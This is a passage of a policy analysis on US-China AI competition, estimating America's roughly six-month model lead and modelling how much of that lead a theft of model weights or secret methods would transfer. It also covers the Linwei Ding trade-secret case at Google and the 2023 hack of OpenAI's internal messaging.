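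The hawks' reply rebuts the claim that China would be just as close without American work to follow, but it is a much weaker argument for locking down laboratories. ChinaTalk's other examples of drafting include reading researchers' blog posts, using efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, and buying training material months later at a fraction of the price. The list also includes spies taking secrets or weights, but a laboratory could stop every spy and still have competitors close behind.

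Seeing that something is possible can greatly help others build it too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Similarly, several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A secret method may therefore be most valuable before the public sees what it can do, which is another reason for laboratories to guard unreleased work more closely than products they already sell.

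Toner rejects the idea that theft accounts for China's success, but she still wants Congress to push laboratories to improve their cybersecurity. She thinks protecting their most important secrets matters as much to American competitiveness as rapid innovation.

### Computing power as the durable advantage

If computing power matters most, that would explain both why America leads and why China's inventiveness hasn't closed the gap. A laboratory with more chips can train larger models, serve more customers and test more ideas. Epoch AI considers three ways a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power might make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying its rival's methods, or training on its rival's outputs. Each closes the gap only if it helps the laboratory with less computing power more than it helps the rival.

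Epoch AI doubts that a poorer laboratory can catch up by inventing better methods. Experiments use most of a laboratory's computing budget, so a richer laboratory can run more of them. It can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Copying methods helps both sides, because American laboratories study Chinese papers too. And a laboratory that learned a new method the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Training on a rival's outputs is the most promising of the three approaches. It might make a tenfold gap several times smaller, but probably wouldn't close it.

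Estimates of the two countries' shares of computing power vary because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace chips to the country where they end up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner, so it leaves out those that Chinese companies smuggled in or rent abroad. An older Epoch AI figure that people still quote is for clusters of AI chips. Li (2026) reports a higher Chinese share in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. That estimate comes from the engineer Wu Hequan and seems to cover all kinds of computing.

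| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power since 2022, by where it ended up | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power owned at the end of 2025 | Over 70%, for the five largest US owners alone | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| All computing capacity, September 2026 | 46% | 21% | Li |
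| Computing power of the leading laboratories, including rented chips | 16 times China's | – | ChinaTalk |

The American advantage in computing power is large on every measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including chips it uses remotely, at the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. Two writers reached nearly the same figure by different methods, though they claim accuracy only to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI's April estimate put Google's holdings alone at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s.

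China will find it hard to catch up quickly by making its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only around 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. China's main advantage is electricity. In *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026), Yew and Wen report that its huge power plant construction programme could help it narrow the gap. But extra electricity doesn't help much without enough chips to use it. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years but is unsure about later years. So "durable" here means a few years, which is still much longer than a leading model usually stays ahead.

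Hawks can reply that China also gets access to American computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Renting is even easier, since American rules let Chinese companies use top Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it. This is a good reason to be wary of relying on chips, but the remedy is tighter control of chips and cloud services, which has little to do with security inside OpenAI.

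A better reply from supporters of laboratory security is that theft gives China a model that American chips have already trained, leaving China's own chips free to run it. The more chips China has, the more useful a stolen model is to it. Chip controls and laboratory security therefore can't replace each other, and a government that sells China more chips has more reason to worry about theft from its laboratories.

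But the country with more chips would still get more out of the same weights, as Harris and Harris noted. If both countries had an automated AI researcher and the present ratio of 16 to 1 held, China could run only about 600 copies for every 10,000 in America. Epoch AI expects that running more automated researchers could eventually widen the gap in ability even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

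The Institute for Progress estimate also allows a rough comparison between chips and secrets. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, and every doubling counts equally, each is worth a little over three months. Aschenbrenner thought American algorithmic secrets could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, or 11 to 22 months on this scale. If he was right, secrets matter about as much as chips, or more, but America would then be roughly two to three years ahead, or about a year and a half to two and a half years after allowing for distillation. Its actual lead is about half a year, so either most of the secrets have already reached China or they were never worth that much.

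Many hawks accept that chips are central. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese companies away from its models, says a shortage of computing power limits China's laboratories, but that they stay close through loopholes in the export rules and large-scale distillation. It thinks acting on both might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press, in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI, China Closes the Technology Gap* (2026), that Washington had worked hard to control what goes into frontier AI and was only now discovering that the outputs transfer technology too. Distillation and Lee's point both concern outputs that laboratories let customers see, so neither gives a reason to think that stolen weights have mattered more than chips so far.

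### Spreading the technology through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether being first matters as much as either side assumes. He told the Senate intelligence committee to distinguish innovation, producing a breakthrough first, from diffusion, getting businesses across the economy to use it (Ding 2023, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*). He thinks diffusion is often the better guide to long-term growth, and that such growth has decided which countries became great powers. The Soviet Union was good at innovation but poor at diffusion, so people who judged it mainly by its innovations overestimated it.

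Ding thought many people overestimated China's technological power because they focused on its ability to innovate and overlooked its weakness in diffusion, the spread of new technology through the economy. He separated the measures of innovation in the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, from its measures of diffusion. The first group included research spending by top companies, and the second included links between businesses and universities. In 2020, China's average world rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, well behind America's 26.9. Ding also counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, as a rough test of which could train AI engineers properly. America had 159 and China had 29.

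If Ding is right, stealing a model would help China's economy less than hawks fear, because millions of workplaces would still have to adopt it. The United States could protect its position by training more people to use AI and helping small businesses adopt it, as Ding recommended. He also advised Congress to stay calm about China's abilities. Other critics of the race worry that talking about a race makes both countries hurry.

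Parts of his 2023 testimony are now out of date. He repeated an earlier judgement that Chinese language models were years behind, not months. He also cited China's slow adoption of industrial robots as a sign of weak diffusion, but Business Today reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index has China leading the world in robot installations. Neither change refutes his general theory, which he still defended in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) with examples from Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States. But they make it harder to share his confidence that China is bad at diffusion.

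They also let hawks object that if diffusion matters most and China is getting better at it, a stolen American model could be very useful there. Ding himself cited an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. He would probably answer that foreign technology is hard to absorb without the practical know-how of the people who developed it. That is true of a factory process and perhaps of a training method, but less true of a finished model, which a competent team can simply run.

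The hawks' main reply is that the contest will be over too soon for diffusion to decide it. *China vs. USA* (2026), a repost of a South China Morning Post interview, summarises Ding's view as a "diffusion marathon" that lasts decades. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to settle the contest within a few years, before most companies have reorganised their work. If he is right, Ding's historical examples are a poor guide to the outcome.

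Ding also conceded that his argument applies less to military power. He pointed out that a military can be slow to spread a new system through its units. But an intelligence agency needs only a small team to start using a stolen hacking model. The hawks' reply therefore already succeeds for hacking, while for superintelligence it depends on a forecast. Ding has the stronger case on ordinary economic competition, because the country that used AI better could fall six months behind on the best model and still come out ahead.

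### Openness and foreign-born researchers

The last objection is that strict secrecy could damage the lead it is supposed to protect, partly by restricting the exchange of ideas. Researchers work faster when they can read one another's results and talk to people elsewhere, and American laboratories still follow the academic literature. This is plausible, but neither Lohn nor Toner estimates how much secrecy would slow research. Hawks can answer that the leading laboratories have mostly stopped publishing their best methods, so much of the harm from closing off has already occurred, and that the country that is ahead usually gives away more than it gets back. That seems a good enough defense of more secrecy between companies and the outside world. It doesn't cover barriers inside a company, where colleagues who can't discuss their work may repeat each other's mistakes.

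The argument that the lead rests on people is much stronger. More than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times, which defines top researchers as those who present papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. That gives America a great advantage, but America could lose it, because more and more of the top researchers who studied in China now stay there to work. Lohn told the commission that American policies had already repelled foreign talent and helped China recruit. He wants more visas, more foreign students and a more welcoming climate.

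Hawks reply that one spy can do more damage than a hundred honest colleagues can make up for. Beijing doesn't need to plant anyone, either, because Lohn says it has tempted and coerced AI researchers into going to China. The danger is real, but excluding everyone with a Chinese passport would send their skills abroad, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned. Those skills might go to Chinese laboratories that would otherwise have had to hack an American company to learn the same things. The policy would also miss American citizens who sell secrets.

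Toner wants "a scalpel" instead of a "sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". She means careful checks on who can see the most sensitive secrets and close monitoring of those who do. This answers the hawks better than an open-door policy would, because it takes the threat from insiders seriously without driving away the immigrants who do much of the work. It wouldn't catch every spy, and some innocent people would face intrusive questions because of where they were born.

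Shutting out foreign customers also has drawbacks. During the Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026, Hindustan Times pointed out that the Trump administration had no control over GLM-5.2, which was announced a day after the licence order. Customers who remember the shutdown have a reason to prefer a slightly worse model that no American official can take away.

Toner adds that laboratories shouldn't use the fear of theft as an excuse to tell the government and the public less about the dangers of AI. She wants them to disclose what their models can do in tests, what goals they train them to pursue, and how far AI has automated their own research. Very little of this would help a Chinese company build a model. A laboratory can keep its training methods secret and still report that its latest system is good at breaking into computers, though a spy who reads the report will know which model's weights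 to target.

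## How much of the lead a theft would transfer

A theft can't transfer more of a lead than the US has, and people disagree about how large that lead is. Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, but some news reports say the gap has practically closed.

### Measuring the lead

Epoch AI combines results from dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Using scores through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

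A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model seven points below the best one is roughly six months behind.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, estimates an ability θ for each AI model and a difficulty δ for each task by finding the values that best fit the models' actual results. It takes a model's chance of solving a task to be σ(θ − δ), where the function σ turns the difference into a probability. That probability is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal, and it rises with the model's ability and falls with the task's difficulty.

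CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a scale fitted to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek's model did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

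DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 got 90% right and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Companies can train their models on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are more convincing. CAISI belongs to a government that would like to be ahead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions.

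The gap looked smaller by the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, to be about as good overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. At hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on an attack against a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the network. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because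 it loses track of a long task.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 at hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
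| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Companies release a new model every few weeks or months, so progress comes in jumps, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this: comparing the Chinese model with the American model scoring just above it, comparing it with the one just below it, or, as he prefers, fitting smooth lines to both countries' results and measuring the distance between them.

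The size of the measured lead can depend heavily on which US model one uses for comparison. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, scores about 139 points on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 (137) and o1 from December 2024 (143). R1 was therefore four months behind if compared with o1-mini, or one month behind if compared with o1.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, and it is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared a day after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which had just beaten the best public American models in one set of coding tests. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, the Associated Press reported. Harder tests had already produced less favorable results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of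 Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes also asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

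Claims that the gap has nearly vanished often rest on percentages. Business Today, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that Anthropic's top model led by 2.7% in March 2026. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an October estimate of 3% by Bloomberg Intelligence, based on a test where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A small difference in scores doesn't show how far behind a model is in time. When strong models all answer the easy questions correctly, they differ only on the hard ones, and an average over all the questions obscures that difference.

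Estimates of the lead can differ even within one index. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months to gain. A likely explanation is that some American models improved in unusually large jumps, so each month of delay left open models further behind in points. AISI reported that two models from April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

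A reasonable estimate of the US lead at the end of 2026 is about six months, though it may grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Nearly all of these estimates compare models that customers can use. A spy inside a laboratory could take something newer.

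CAISI's July tests give some idea of how much this matters, because they included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. In a wider version of the test on Chrome's flaws, which gave credit for partial progress, China's GLM-5.2 scored 21%. GPT-5.5, the best generally available American model in the comparison, scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. On this measure, GLM-5.2 trailed the withheld model by 36 points, almost twice the 20 points by which it trailed GPT-5.5.

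If American laboratories finish a model three months before they release it, a six-month gap between public models means a real gap of up to nine months. The real gap would be smaller if Chinese laboratories also held back their best work. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much they hold back, though a company whose strategy is to give its models away has less reason to wait.

Longer safety testing before release would increase this stock of unreleased models. ChinaTalk argues that such delays would probably preserve America's real lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. That seems right if nobody steals the unreleased models. But laboratories would also hold them for longer, so a thief could gain more by stealing them.

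### Stealing the newest model once

Suppose China trails America by L months and steals its newest model, and that China has enough chips and can use the model at once. The gap falls to zero, but Chinese researchers can't yet build anything better than the stolen model because their own work is still L months behind. American laboratories carry on as before, so the gap grows by a month each month and returns to L after L months.

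At a time t months after the theft, the gap is t months instead of L, so the United States is missing L − t months of its lead. Adding up the missing lead over the L months until the gap recovers gives L²/2, the area of a triangle whose base and height are both L. The unit is months of lead multiplied by months of time. For a six-month lead the loss is 18, which means the lead averages three months instead of six for half a year. For a 24-month lead the loss is 288, because the lead averages 12 months instead of 24 for two years.

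The loss rises with the square of the lead because, when the lead is longer, a theft erases more of it in absolute terms and rebuilding it takes longer. This helps explain much of the disagreement over laboratory security. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead, in which case a single theft would be a disaster. For a country six months ahead, a theft would be a serious setback lasting about half a year.

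Some of the example's assumptions are easy to change:

| Case | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| 6-month lead, one theft | 18 |
| The same, but the thief needs 2 months to get the model working | 8 |
| The same, but the thief needs 3 months | 4.5 |
| 6-month lead, and the stolen model helps China so much that the gap regrows at half the speed | 36 |
| 9-month lead, counting unreleased models | 40.5 |
| 24-month lead, one theft | 288 |
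| 6-month lead, a theft every 3 months, over one year | 54 |

Slow connections and unfamiliar software would protect a short lead fairly well by delaying the thief. If the thief needs d months to copy the model and set it up, the gap falls only to d months, and the loss is (L − d)²/2. A two-month delay therefore prevents more than half the loss when the lead is six months, but only about 16% when the lead is 24 months.

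The thief may also learn from the stolen model. Chinese companies could see its full reasoning and train their next models on its answers without using false accounts. If this lets them match half of each month's American progress, the gap takes a year to regrow and the loss doubles to 36. Harris and Harris think China might even take the lead, but for that a Chinese laboratory would need to be very good at building on a model it hadn't designed.

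Repeated theft is much worse than a single theft. If spies take the newest model every three months, the gap never exceeds three months and averages six weeks. The average would be the same if America had started with a two-year lead, because the gap now depends on how often spies steal rather than on American research. Khanna feared that one click could wipe out the lead, but in this example a single theft does so only momentarily, and a lasting loss requires repeated theft.

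The example also assumes that no theft has shortened the present lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese ability into what China makes for itself and what it gets from the United States. They count espionage in the second part, along with smuggled chips, distillation and the help Chinese researchers get from using American models. If China regularly steals secrets, a measured gap of six months already reflects those thefts, and better security would widen it.

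Ending distillation would also lengthen the US lead, which would make theft more damaging. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The loss of a 13.5-month lead to one theft would measure about 91 on the scale used here, more than four times as much as the loss of a 6.5-month lead.

### The chips to run it

How much of the stolen model's value China gets depends on its chips, but running one copy doesn't take many. Nvidia's H200, which Washington agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy, has 141 gigabytes of memory. If the weights fill three terabytes, which fits Toner's estimate, they would take up 22 of these chips. Three standard servers with eight chips each would hold them, with a little room left for the model's working memory. An intelligence agency could easily afford these servers and could immediately start using the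 model to look for flaws in American software.

Ten thousand separate copies on the same servers would need 240,000 chips. One copy can work on many requests at once, so fewer chips would be needed in practice. Serving a country's businesses would still take a large part of China's supply, and those chips would be unavailable for training.

The stolen model may also be expensive to run. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which is about as capable. Those are the developers' advertised prices, which include profit, so the difference in running costs may be smaller. Still, a country short of chips has little reason to give its office workers a stolen American model when a cheaper Chinese one will do. It would probably keep the stolen one for hard problems, such as hacking and research, and for training smaller models.

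So a theft would transfer less in ordinary business than the L²/2 example implies, but the example is about right for a small group of government hackers.

### What secret methods are worth

Aschenbrenner thought American algorithmic secrets could be as valuable to China as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. Situational Awareness bases this estimate on the rate at which better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result, which it puts at about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year. At that rate, a lead of t years in methods is equivalent to having 10^(0.5t) times the computing power.

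At that rate, a six-month lead in methods is worth about 1.8 times the computing power, a two-year lead ten times, and a four-year lead 100 times. Aschenbrenner's figures therefore describe what American laboratories would build up if they stayed years ahead and kept their discoveries to themselves, not what China could gain by stealing everything today.

He did allow for other gains on top, which he called "unhobbling". These are changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or teaching it to reason step by step before answering. He gives no rate for them in his essay on security. If one supposes, for illustration, that they add as much again, each lead becomes more valuable:

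| Lead in methods | Efficiency alone | Efficiency plus equal other gains |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times the computing power | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 4 years | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Even with this generous allowance, a six-month lead is equivalent to about a threefold increase in computing power, which is large but far less than a 10- or 100-fold increase. Aschenbrenner guessed that American chip controls raised the cost of computing power for Chinese laboratories about threefold, so stealing six months of methods might cancel that disadvantage once.

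Later estimates of efficiency don't change the result much. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that methods were improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, they would improve twofold in six months and tenfold in about 20 months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that the improvement since 2012 had been much slower for small models than for large ones. If that still holds, a laboratory with fewer chips gains less from the same secret, because it can't train models large enough to benefit fully.

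All these figures may now measure the wrong thing, because they mostly concern pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training took 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take only 7% by late 2026. More than half now goes to post-training, the later stage where models practise tasks and learn to reason. Nobody has a comparably good measure of how fast post-training methods improve, so the secrets that matter most today may be worth more or less than the table implies.

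Another check doesn't depend on any theory of methods. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation saves China about six months, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The present US lead is also about six months, so if American methods accounted for all of it, stealing them would be worth roughly a fourfold increase in chips.

Secret methods can't account for the entire lead, because benchmark scores also reflect computing power. A model can score higher because its developer knew something or paid for a longer training run, and the score doesn't show which. On the institute's figures, chips and distillation alone produce almost exactly the observed gap, which would mean that secret methods explain none of it. The estimates are too rough to take literally, but anyone who thinks methods are the main source of today's lead has to explain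 why chips matter so little.

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a breakthrough, such as the methods he thought China would need to get past the data wall, can do more than save computing power. He was right in one sense about how much those methods mattered. Since September 2024, the best models overall, which use step-by-step reasoning, have improved by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, while models without it have improved by only six. A country that never learned the technique would have fallen another eight points behind each year, or about seven months of progress.

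Chinese developers quickly learned to train reasoning models, even though OpenAI had kept its training method secret. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after o1-mini, the earliest American reasoning model in Epoch AI's series, and scored higher.

### When the gap might not regrow

In the example of a stolen model, the US regains its lead because American researchers keep developing better models while the stolen one stays the same. This reasoning would not apply to a stolen model that could do AI research itself, because the thief could use it to develop better models too.

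In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an American company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up work on the next. Early in 2027, Chinese spies, who already have people inside the company, copy the weights of one model, Agent-2. China uses the model for its own research and stays only two to three months behind for the rest of the year.

AI 2027 treats whether China would steal again as a toss-up, but has it steal only Agent-2. After that theft, OpenBrain shuts down many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. Agent-3 is a file of about ten terabytes, and copying it through the remaining connections would take more than three months. By then China would have built something nearly as good itself. The formula for a slow thief gives the same answer, because a thief gains nothing when copying takes as long as the lead lasts.

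Critics think the scenario overstates the difficulty of a second theft. A government that already has agents inside the company and understands how it built its models would have a good chance of getting in again. Laboratories have been moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, so the weights may take less time to copy. The government might not even need the whole file, because a spy could collect a model's answers and use them to train a Chinese model, which might capture most of what the expensive post-training had added. The growing share of post-training makes this more plausible, although the thief would still need a good model to train and the chips to train it.

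Whether the gap regrows after such a theft depends on how much the model speeds up research in each country. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an automated researcher lets American laboratories work four times as fast. If China doesn't have it, the lead grows from six months to 42 within a year, counted in months of progress at the present pace. If China steals it but has so few chips that it works only twice as fast, the gap drops to zero and then grows to 24 months over the same year. If China can use it as well as the Americans do, the gap stays at zero.

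The middle case seems more likely than the last, which Aschenbrenner feared, while America has far more chips. America would still pull ahead, but after a year its lead would be 18 months shorter than without the theft, a loss of three times its present six-month lead. Each month of lead would also represent more progress by then. Laboratories working four times as fast as today would cover the current gap in six weeks, so even models a short time apart could be very different.

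The calculation holds each country's research speed fixed, but the speeds would probably change, since a better model would make research faster still. Progress in each country could then compound, and a small difference in chips or timing might become a large one. The difference might also fade if research ran into limits that more copies of a model can't overcome, such as the number of large experiments a laboratory can run.

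It is hard to tell from outside how close real models are to this. In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote that AI might arrive sooner than people had thought. They cited a November assessment by METR, which measures AI abilities, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. American models are much better than Chinese ones at some of the work involved. On PortBench, the programming test that companies can't train for, Mythos Preview scored 80% in July and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. But PortBench tests translating an existing program, which is very different from deciding which experiment to run.

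The overall pace of AI progress shows no clear sign of an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as a straight line, whereas self-reinforcing progress should curve upwards. If AI tools were helping American laboratories far more than Chinese ones, the gap between them should also have widened. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed instead, from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

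Neither observation rules out a large effect. The figures for the gap leave out withheld models, and an acceleration would appear in those first. AI tools may also be making up for slower gains elsewhere, a possibility Anthropic allowed for when it revised its threshold in July. Chinese researchers can use many of the same tools by opening accounts under false names, so both countries may be speeding up together.

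## What has been taken from American laboratories so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a government has stolen the weights of a leading American model. Reuters reported in October 2026 that few such thefts by anyone are publicly known. The other known or claimed losses are of different kinds: an engineer copied Google's data-centre designs, a hacker read messages inside OpenAI, a criminal gang claimed to have stolen a supplier's training data, and Chinese companies posed as ordinary customers to collect millions of answers from American models. It is much less clear how much any of this helped China.

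### The engineer who copied Google's designs

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped the chips in its data centres run efficiently. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a year he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

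The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems for using other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The files would help with building a data centre for training AI, but they did not include a model's weights or the recipe for training one. The software is probably more useful to a Chinese company than the chip designs, because it could adapt the software's ideas to whatever chips it has.

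Ding seems to have wanted to get rich. About three weeks after his first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent five months in China and helped Rongshu look for investors, then founded his own company, Zhisuan. In November 2023 he sent its members a document about Google's computing platform containing the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

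Google's security was reasonable by ordinary standards. It limited sensitive documents to staff who needed them, logged file transfers, and restricted network access for employees travelling in China. Yet it noticed Ding only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google heard that he had presented himself in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It then searched his past activity and found the original uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. It also found that another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

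At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, an FBI official called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

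Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors have to show that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, and Chhabria ruled that they had not, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his order, which concerns what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he did most of the copying. The evidence about the Chinese government in the indictment is from later. Ding's presentation citing national AI policies dates from November 2023, and he applied to a state talent programme in Shanghai that December.

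Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding must also pay more than $189,000. The prison term was well above the standard guideline range, which was zero to six months according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but light for a crime that officials had described as a threat to American technological leadership. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

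Ding's case is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese government is stealing from laboratories. It more strongly supports protecting assets according to their value, because a Chinese start-up can gain from stolen designs whether or not the government asked for them. None of the files was dangerous as the laboratories' safety policies define danger.

The State Department went further than the court on 19 October, when it sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had invested in Zhisuan, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It did so under a law against the theft of American intellectual property, according to UDN's *美制裁中國籍前Google工程師相關公司 北京促撤回措施*. The sanctions on MiraclePlus give other Chinese investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

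China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It attributed China's progress in AI to long-term basic research and investment, and said the country's achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry was denying a much broader claim than the one the jury had accepted. But it may well be right that Ding's files did little for Chinese AI, since prosecutors described Zhisuan's supercomputer as planned, not built.

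### Break-ins at OpenAI and Mercor

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). But a discussion of how to design a model is the kind of short, easily copied secret that Aschenbrenner most wanted laboratories to protect. He wrote his memo to OpenAI's board after this breach.

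OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They thought the hacker was a private person and knew of nothing linking him to another country's government, so they saw no threat to national security. They may have been right, but law enforcement had no chance to check, and a private hacker can also sell what he finds. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, and only because two people talked to a reporter.

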